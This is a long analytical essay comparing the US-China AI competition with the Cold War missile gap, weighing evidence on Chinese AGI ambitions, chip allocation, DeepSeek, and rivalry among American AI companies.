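In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the satellite Sputnik two months later. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. If they built enough missiles before the Americans did, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

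Nobody in Washington knew how many missiles the Soviets would build. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) recorded the forecasts that different agencies had made in 1960:

| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The forecasts of Soviet forces matched the forecasters' interests. The Air Force ran America's ICBMs and bombers, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest forecasts.

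Even those estimates were too high. By the middle of 1961, estimates of the current Soviet ICBM force ran from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum in the State Department's historical records. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that analysts cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers that September, after receiving new intelligence. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the true number was four, against about forty American ICBMs. A later intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), also puts the number of first-generation launchers at four.

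The missile gap benefited John F. Kennedy and the companies that made the missiles, as well as the Air Force. Kennedy campaigned on it, and according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, it helped him win the presidency and justified a large military build-up.

Yet the Soviet Union also contributed to the scare. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, lied when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The September 1961 estimate supported earlier figures for Soviet medium-range missiles, so the danger to America's allies in Europe was real. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it, though the CIA had a reputation to protect.

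The September estimate is the closest this history comes to the test in Richardson's equation. Believed Soviet strength (y in the equation) dropped sharply within a few months, and by October 1961 the Kennedy administration was saying publicly that America was ahead. American missile building did not drop with it, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. This was partly because missile programs take years to complete and American analysts expected the Soviet force to grow again, to more than 200 launchers by mid-1964. But the American force grew about twenty-five-fold after its main justification collapsed, so much of that growth must have had another cause.

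The bomber gap of the mid-1950s had followed a similar course. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

Critics of AI policy like to compare the AI race to the missile gap, and some advocates of faster AI development have invited the comparison. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that America faced a "compute gap", according to the Obsolete article. If he meant that China was ahead, he was wrong, since most of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States. According to the same article, the 793-page report in which a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style program contains no evidence that China was racing to AGI. The comparison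 is imperfect, though, because the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles in 1961, whereas the leading Chinese models are available for anyone to download and test.

### A mistake in Moscow

The Soviet Union made a similar error about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. So the Soviet Union violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

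According to *Are you really in a race?*, the mistaken belief was at least part of the reason. Outsiders can't easily tell how large a part, because the program was secret and Soviet officials who wanted it had a strong incentive to describe it as a response. The case fits Evangelista's picture of a centralized system that reacts strongly to foreign developments, even imagined ones.

The case also shows that disarming may not be enough to reduce a rival's fears. The United States had eliminated the weapons and publicly said so, but the Soviets didn't believe it. Similarly, a Chinese statement that Beijing isn't racing to AGI can slow the Americans only if they believe it. An American government that is reacting to China but doesn't believe the statement will behave much like one acting for domestic reasons.

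### When both sides really were arming

Some arms races are responses to a real foreign rival. Before the First World War, Britain openly tied the size of its fleet to those of its rivals, aiming to match the next two largest navies combined. Germany then began building battleships. In January 1907 Admiral Eduard Capelle, a senior adviser to the German navy secretary, warned against building faster because Germany "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race", as Joseph Maiolo relates in his introduction to *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). Germany sped up anyway. The next year Lord Esher, a courtier who lobbied for the armed forces, wrote, "Let Germany force the pace, but let England win the race", and demanded two British ships for every German one.

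Esher was in effect asking for k = 2, or two British ships for every German one. If the restraining effect of cost is set at 1 for both sides, Germany would only have had to answer each British ship with more than half a ship for both fleets to grow without limit. The German fleet existed and Britain was responding to it, but Esher, a lobbyist, was trying to make that response stronger. Interests at home can speed up a race by making a government respond more strongly to its rival, as well as by pushing for more arms whatever the rival does or by exaggerating the threat.

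The two main theories of what causes arms races grew out of the years before the First World War. Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that every measure one nation takes leads to countermeasures by others. Lewis Fry Richardson expressed this idea in equations. Others blamed the "merchants of death", the private arms makers who profited from international quarrels. Philip Noel-Baker made that case at length in 1936.

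The Soviet build-up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was also real, and American intelligence underestimated it after overestimating the Soviets when they had few missiles. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts in the 1960s had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

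The timing suggests that American belief in a missile gap helped bring about the Soviet force that Americans had imagined. The United States built hundreds of missiles against a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and the Soviets then worked to catch up. When they passed the Americans, the United States kept its 1,054 launchers but put several warheads on many of its missiles. A researcher who counted launchers would conclude that the United States wasn't reacting, while one who counted warheads might conclude that it was. Smith warns that this happens often, since estimates of k depend heavily on what the researcher measures.

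By the late 1960s, some American analysts had begun to suspect that the action-reaction theory, in which each side arms in response to the other, was leading to bad policy. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, describes three Cold War studies that grew out of this worry, two of them highly classified.

### Signs to look for in AI

China's AI capability will not drop to zero, but it does change, and estimates of it rise and fall as Chinese companies release surprisingly strong models or run short of chips. How Americans act after such changes is better evidence of what drives the race than anything executives or officials say about their motives.

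| What to look at | If rivalry with China sets the pace | If domestic forces set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company releases a surprisingly strong model | American spending plans or government rules soon change | Plans stay much as they were, and people cite China more often |
| China turns out to be weaker than Americans feared | Companies or officials ease off | The pace holds, and people give other reasons for it |
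| An American company releases a strong model | Its American competitors respond less than they would to an equally strong Chinese one | They respond as much or more |
| The order of events | Officials see a threat and then look for ways to go faster | Companies plan to go fast, and cite China when somebody proposes a limit |
| Estimates of the Chinese threat | People with nothing to gain agree with people who have much to gain | The estimates rise with what the estimator stands to gain |
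| A choice between selling to China and holding it back | Americans give up the sales | Americans make the sales |

The first two rows deserve the most weight because they describe a change in y. The others are easier to explain away. For example, a company might sell to China because it believes a dependent rival is safer, and the people who know most about a threat often work in the industry that profits from it.

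Companies and the government also need separate tests. The strongest version of the rivalry explanation holds that China matters through its effect on Washington, so a company ignoring every Chinese release would not be evidence against it. The test for the government is whether officials approve power plants or reject safety rules when they would have decided otherwise if China had no AI industry.

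The timing of spending can mislead because data centers take a long time to plan and build. Spending that rises a month after a Chinese release was probably already under way, and a real response might not appear in the accounts for a year or more.

### Where AI differs from missiles

An American missile maker in 1960 had one important customer, the Pentagon, which would have bought fewer missiles without a Soviet threat. The company therefore had a strong reason to talk up the threat. AI companies sell to the public and to other businesses, and they raise money from investors who hope for large profits, so they could move very fast without mentioning China. When they do mention it, they may want something that customers and investors can't provide, such as electricity, permits, export licenses or freedom from regulation. Proof that an AI company had exaggerated the Chinese threat would therefore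 reveal much less about why it moves fast than similar proof would about the missile maker.

The cost term in Richardson's equation also works differently for AI. Each missile is an expense that makes the next harder to afford, but a better AI model can bring in revenue that pays for its successor, so cost slows the buildup less. Smith discusses work by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last, would undermine Richardson's whole approach. Such a competition can have more than one equilibrium, and a country that gets ahead may find it easier to stay there. If AI works this way, the speed of its development could reflect ordinary business incentives as well as fear of a rival.

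The equation also includes only one rival, but each American laboratory has several, most of them in the same country, and its managers can react to all of them at once. If we treat the United States as a single actor, we may mistake a race between a few companies in California for constant domestic pressure. American and Chinese developers may also be responding to the same technical breakthroughs, which would make them speed up together even if neither cared what the other was doing.

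Finally, Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom the Bulletin article quotes, adds that a country can fairly easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. A leader would find it easier to bluff about secret military AI than Khrushchev did about missiles. Bluffing about commercial models is harder, because companies publish them and outsiders can test them within days. Americans therefore know more about China's released models than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1960, but the models reveal little about how the Chinese government means to use them.

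## What is China trying to achieve with AI?

The Chinese government mainly wants AI to be used throughout the economy and to run on Chinese chips. Several founders of Chinese AI companies want AGI. The Chinese military wants AI for war. Americans who say that "China" is racing to AGI often merge these three groups, which have different goals and budgets.

### What the government has written down

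In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030.

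Parts of the plan sound like a race, with its drafters calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanting China to have a "first-mover advantage". But the revenue target was modest. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in the Obsolete article that it is not far from an ordinary commercial forecast for 2030, which put China's AI market at $155 billion and the United States' at $224 billion. If officials had expected to have AGI by then, they would presumably have set a higher target.

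The State Council's next big statement, in August 2025, was about adoption. It set out how to carry out the "AI+" initiative from the government's 2024 work report. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Officials want adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They list uses from crop breeding and elder care to bidding for public contracts. They set no goal for AGI or for owning the world's most capable model, though they do want breakthroughs in building very large computing clusters.

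In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan. Five-year plans guide budgets and what officials work on. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, continues the AI+ initiative and says China will "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It mentions AGI in part of one sentence, which promises to encourage several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It promises "feasibility studies" for very large computing clusters.

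According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the planners want "extraordinary measures" to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology, and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits. They wrote about AGI as something to explore, so officials reading the plan can tell that chips are more urgent.

### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term in the Five-Year Plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "all-purpose", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

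Translators have disagreed since 2017 about the meaning of a term in the State Council's AI plan, which listed it as a research topic. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as an early sign that Beijing wanted AGI.

Officials' actions after using the term are better evidence of what they meant than the dictionary is. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer and a skeptic about whether China was racing to AGI. The believer cites a meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, where the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed developing *tongyong* AI. The skeptic answers that the party's newspaper, People's Daily, soon explained the phrase by contrasting specialized systems with ones that can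 do several jobs. The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. Projects in that round were to have data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025, far too few to build models that could compete with the leading American ones.

Some Chinese officials and scientists clearly have human-level AI in mind. In 2020, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a research institute that is trying to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving "from weak AI to strong AI". A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on five-year plans, so even a short phrase in one can affect spending. But another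 finds it significant that the planners gave less than half a sentence in 140 pages to what would be the most important invention in history.

The phrase "exploring pathways" is probably a deliberate hedge. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which reviews all thirty mentions of AI in the plan, describes it as careful wording that does not commit Beijing to a date or a single method. Many of the plan's other passages on AI repeat the August 2025 document almost word for word.

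### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that the Chinese government wants AGI. In this account, Chinese leaders want both scientific breakthroughs and wide adoption, and believe each helps the other. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a way to take the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones". In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Local governments in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai had meanwhile set up AGI programs. One national competition in Anhui attracted more than 300 teams, and winners could get subsidies worth millions.

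This is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI and don't intend to leave basic research to the Americans. The claim that they are pursuing AGI is mostly inference. Jamestown concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, and it counts the AI+ targets for devices and agents as "applied AGI". By that definition, almost any country with an AI industry is pursuing AGI. The local programs are more specific, but ChinaTalk's skeptic notes that their details are largely about health care, city management and self-driving cars.

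Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and Jack Shanahan wrote opinion articles that criticized America's narrow focus on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use. Researchers at CSET agreed that China is ahead in diffusion but replied that it has also kept up a state-sponsored search for AGI by several routes at once. Some Chinese scientists build large language models like the American ones. Others model AI on the brain, connect computers to human brains, or work on "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that learn by acting in the physical world.

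Several prominent Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the likeliest route to an early form of AGI, because a machine in the real world never runs out of new data. If they are right, a factory full of robots is both a commercial project and AGI research, and the usual distinction between diffusion and AGI would no longer hold. Counting chips in data centers would then understate what China is doing. The planners seem to share this interest, since they name embodied AI as a priority. Before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati also expected them to bet heavily on robots (*China’s next five-year bet on AI*).

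CSET makes a good case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI, but that doesn't mean it is racing to get there. The state is funding several approaches with no deadline, as a government would if it thought AGI might matter but didn't know when or how it would come.

Chinese regulators have also been willing to slow their own companies. Baidu had a chatbot ready to demonstrate in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a license before offering it to the general public. The delay is stronger evidence of restraint than Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China won't engage in "unrestrained international competition", because it put a Chinese company at a disadvantage. But the evidence is limited, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits to release the last one. According to Obsolete, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called a July 2024 party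 document the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

### What the founders want

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. ChinaTalk quotes Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot, calling it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), spoke of research into superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Eddie Wu of Alibaba made a commercial argument that AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth, because wages make up about half of the world's economic output. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was "far from AGI", and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI has retreated from building its own large models.

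Founders in both China and America say such things to raise money. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours in a private meeting with investors. A transcript leaked in July, and it is the best evidence of what he believes. DeepSeek hasn't officially confirmed the transcript, but an institution that took part in the investment told a Chinese newspaper it was genuine, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

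Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on AGI and that everything else is a by-product, the Hangzhou journalist Lin (林, 2026) reports in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. He said he was in no hurry to make money. He compared chatbots and business software to sesame seeds and said the watermelon would come later. He probably meant it, because people who want investors' money don't usually tell them to wait for a return.

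Liang's remarks on how fast DeepSeek should move were mixed. He said his staff seldom work overtime, because research needs a relaxed atmosphere, and he described restraint as the company's strategy. But he also wanted to shrink the American lead to six months and then three, and said DeepSeek would train larger models if it had the resources. According to a summary of the transcript by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026)), he said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up using one-twentieth of the Americans' compute. He put China 12 to 18 months behind, much further than recent test scores suggest. He plans for AI to eventually learn continuously and develop its own next version.

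So at least one leading Chinese company is trying to build AGI and measures itself against the Americans. Its closest competitors may still be Chinese. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that the country's AI laboratories compete with one another to survive far more than they coordinate against the United States. He says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. But he thinks Beijing can still redirect these companies when it believes vital national interests are at stake. Chinese companies may therefore be hurrying because of each other, which is also the domestic explanation for American companies' speed.

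### Where the money goes

The Chinese state has spent heavily on technology, but not on a single push for AGI. ChinaTalk's skeptic estimates that the special AI program from around 2017 received only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. That money is for chips, data and algorithms, but also for robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. A national fund for the chip industry raised another $47 billion.

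China's aims are hard to infer from its chip spending because chips are useful for AGI, factories and missiles alike. The amount spent is easier to compare with American spending. Alibaba's early 2025 plan, the largest AI infrastructure investment ever by a private Chinese company, came to about $17.5 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have announced $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings.

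Chinese companies are limited by the supply of chips as well as by money. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is on course to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. American export controls keep Huawei from getting the best manufacturing equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable 2028 supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

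### Has China pooled its chips?

A government racing to AGI with too few chips would probably gather them in one place and give them to its best laboratory. Satellite images offer a way to check whether China is doing this. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated how much power its computers could use by counting the cooling units on the roofs and estimating how much heat these could remove. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings held.

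Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 12% given the uncertainty about Horinger. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, and only two of the others they studied closely are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

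Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, where they can use chips that they may not be able to import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Here is how these amounts compare:

| Computing power | Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips |
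|---|---|
| DeepSeek's total, by Liang's account in May 2026 | about 20,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | about 81,000 |
| Every Ascend 910C chip that Huawei had sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 |
| Foreign capacity rented by Chinese companies in 2026 | about 1 million |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |

The third row assumes, as Cottier and Bye do, that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips and that each is about three-quarters as powerful as an H100. If the government had put them all in one place, the site would have had more than eight times Horinger's capacity and about 60% of Colossus 2's. Instead, Horinger had about 11% of them by August 2026, and probably serves many customers.

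The allocation of chips among companies doesn't look like an AGI program either. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked Meituan's account and found it technically plausible, with a final training run of about a month. If officials were allocating chips based on how determined each company is to build AGI, DeepSeek should have had more than Meituan.

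China hasn't pooled its chips, which shows that the state hasn't organized a national project on the scale its industry would allow. Chinese companies could still be racing, since American chips are also spread among competing companies.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is even harder to reconcile with a sprint. After Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. It also told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, while American rules require H200s sold to Chinese customers to stay in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Graylin (2026) cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold.

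*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Leaders who thought AGI was a few years away and would settle the balance of power would surely buy as many as they could. Beijing's restrictions on H200s instead keep customers for Huawei and reduce China's dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, which makes sense for a government preparing for a long contest. The policy also burdens the companies that do want AGI, because they have to adapt their models to weaker chips.

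### What the military wants

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what Chinese planners call "intelligentized" warfare, meaning war fought with the help of AI. The defense publisher Janes reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritizes this transition, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. As early as 2017, the State Council wanted AI to be widely used in national defense by 2025, and told civilian and military researchers to share their platforms.

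China and the United States are plainly rivals in military AI. But a drone doesn't need AGI, and armies often use fairly old models because they have to test them first. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese government agencies face much shorter testing delays. If so, China's military could gain more from adopting AI quickly than from having the best model.

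Published plans are a poor guide to secret military work, and the PLA might have an AGI project that outsiders don't know about. A large project would be hard to hide, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

### The commission's missing evidence

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked in the commission's report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg didn't reply to Lovely's request for comment.

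Lovely also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". They defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which are different goals for a crash program. None of this proves Helberg wrong, and Lovely doesn't claim to know that China isn't racing. But the commissioners were asking Congress for a wartime effort, so they should have shown that China was racing.

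In a reply to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described meetings that Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, had with investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. According to Gwern, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. People there had a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it a few years later and sell it more cheaply. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars training a single model without clear support from the very top.

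Hsu's account deserves some weight because he had spent years telling people that China was about to overtake the West. But it is one visitor's impression, retold by someone else, and it predates DeepSeek's breakthrough. It also doesn't fit the views of Liang, who says DeepSeek is behind because it lacks resources, and who wants to close the gap.

A later staff bulletin from the commission, *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (USCC, 2026), is more concrete. It describes Chinese leaders pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware, and reports that several of those companies face accusations of distilling American models.

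### What changed in the second half of 2026

In 2025, ChinaTalk's writers judged that the skeptic had won the debate. They said they might change their minds if the government or major investors started concentrating resources radically and also changed their public statements.

Investors are putting more money into Chinese AI labs. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Lin reports that about 20 billion yuan came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The other investors included Tencent and the national AI industry fund, so the Chinese state now owns part of a company that Liang says exists to build AGI. Moonshot's latest round reached $3.5 billion, according to Cunningham. These sums are harder to dismiss than the $1 billion Alibaba put into Moonshot, which the skeptic called "peanuts", but they are still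 small compared with American spending.

Chinese chips have improved too. Cunningham estimates that a company with access to 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips for much of a year could develop a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because demand inside China is now so strong (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

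The government's stated aims have changed much less. The Five-Year Plan's line on general AI is new but cautious, and the targets are still about adoption and self-reliance. Helberg's claim about China is therefore better supported than it was in 2024 if it refers to DeepSeek, but about as poorly supported as before if it refers to the leadership in Beijing.

DeepSeek is planning a cluster of Huawei chips that would use about a gigawatt of power, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers now running at Horinger use about 170 megawatts, so DeepSeek's cluster would use nearly six times as much. Huawei can't easily supply that many chips while serving all its other customers. The next thing to watch is whether DeepSeek gets them anyway, because that would probably mean somebody in Beijing had decided to put AGI first.

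## What sets the pace of the American AI companies?

American AI companies may be hurrying mainly because of one another, as Graylin argues Chinese companies are. The American companies' release dates and their founders' emails mostly suggest that they are responding to American rivals. But Chinese models have affected what American companies charge, and fear of China may get those companies more help from Washington.

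### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", and the two men launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their messages, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

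OpenAI was competing for staff before it had a product. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months after the launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that the best researchers would take notice.

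Musk raised China in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about the State Council's new AI plan. He warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." The change was to set up a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Musk had discussed this with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, eight days earlier, according to the timeline that OpenAI (2024) published with the emails. The day before that discussion, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had compared OpenAI's 600 graphics chips with roughly 100,000 at one of Google's laboratories. China therefore seems to have been an additional reason for a change that the founders were already considering because of the cost of keeping up with Google.

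OpenAI chose which emails to publish while fighting Musk in court, so the published emails may not be a fair sample. The founders also had little reason to worry about Chinese laboratories in 2015, when none was close to Google. The emails are good evidence of how the American race began, but weaker evidence of why it is fast now.

The next two big entrants also came out of quarrels at OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues after disagreements over the company's direction and how to make AI safe, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in March 2023.

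Google's reaction to ChatGPT is perhaps the clearest case of one American company speeding up another. Google had built conversational models but was cautious about releasing them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced a rival chatbot, Bard. No Chinese company had done anything comparable to prompt Google's response.

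### Fear of someone else's AGI

Elite competition is rivalry within one country among founders, investors, officials and political factions for money, status and influence. Some AI founders also have an unusual motive, the fear of what another founder would do with AGI.

In 2017 Musk asked for a majority stake in OpenAI's planned for-profit company, the job of chief executive, and initial control of the board. Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed. Then they sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that OpenAI shouldn't adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk called the email the final straw. Four months later he told them that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he soon left.

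Ambition and money were motives alongside these fears. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Altman has described Musk's lawsuit as a business dispute, calling Musk "a competitor", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. That description serves Altman's interests, but Musk did have a competing company by then.

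Fear of a rival makes companies move faster when they also believe that a small lead can become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains the reasoning behind this belief: once AI systems do most AI research, the company with the best system improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. It also quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A founder who believes this has to worry about the company's closest rival. For Anthropic that is OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic released its best model, and OpenAI released one of about the same quality two days later. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months.

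Fear of a rival getting AGI first has also created more rivals. Altman started OpenAI because he feared Google would get there first, and OpenAI made Google hurry. Anthropic's founders and Musk then each started another competitor. Brockman saw the risk of racing as early as January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Most of this money buys data centers and the chips inside them, though the totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies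 expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

The companies are paying for this largely from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

Smaller companies rely on private investors, who put far more into American AI than into Chinese AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, though these totals leave out much of the Chinese state's investment.

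Washington contributes little directly by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it pays all four in full, the $800 million total will be about 0.2% of what the four big spenders invested that year. So unlike the missile makers of 1960, the AI companies don't get most of their income from government spending driven by fear of a foreign rival.

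### What investors and recruits reward

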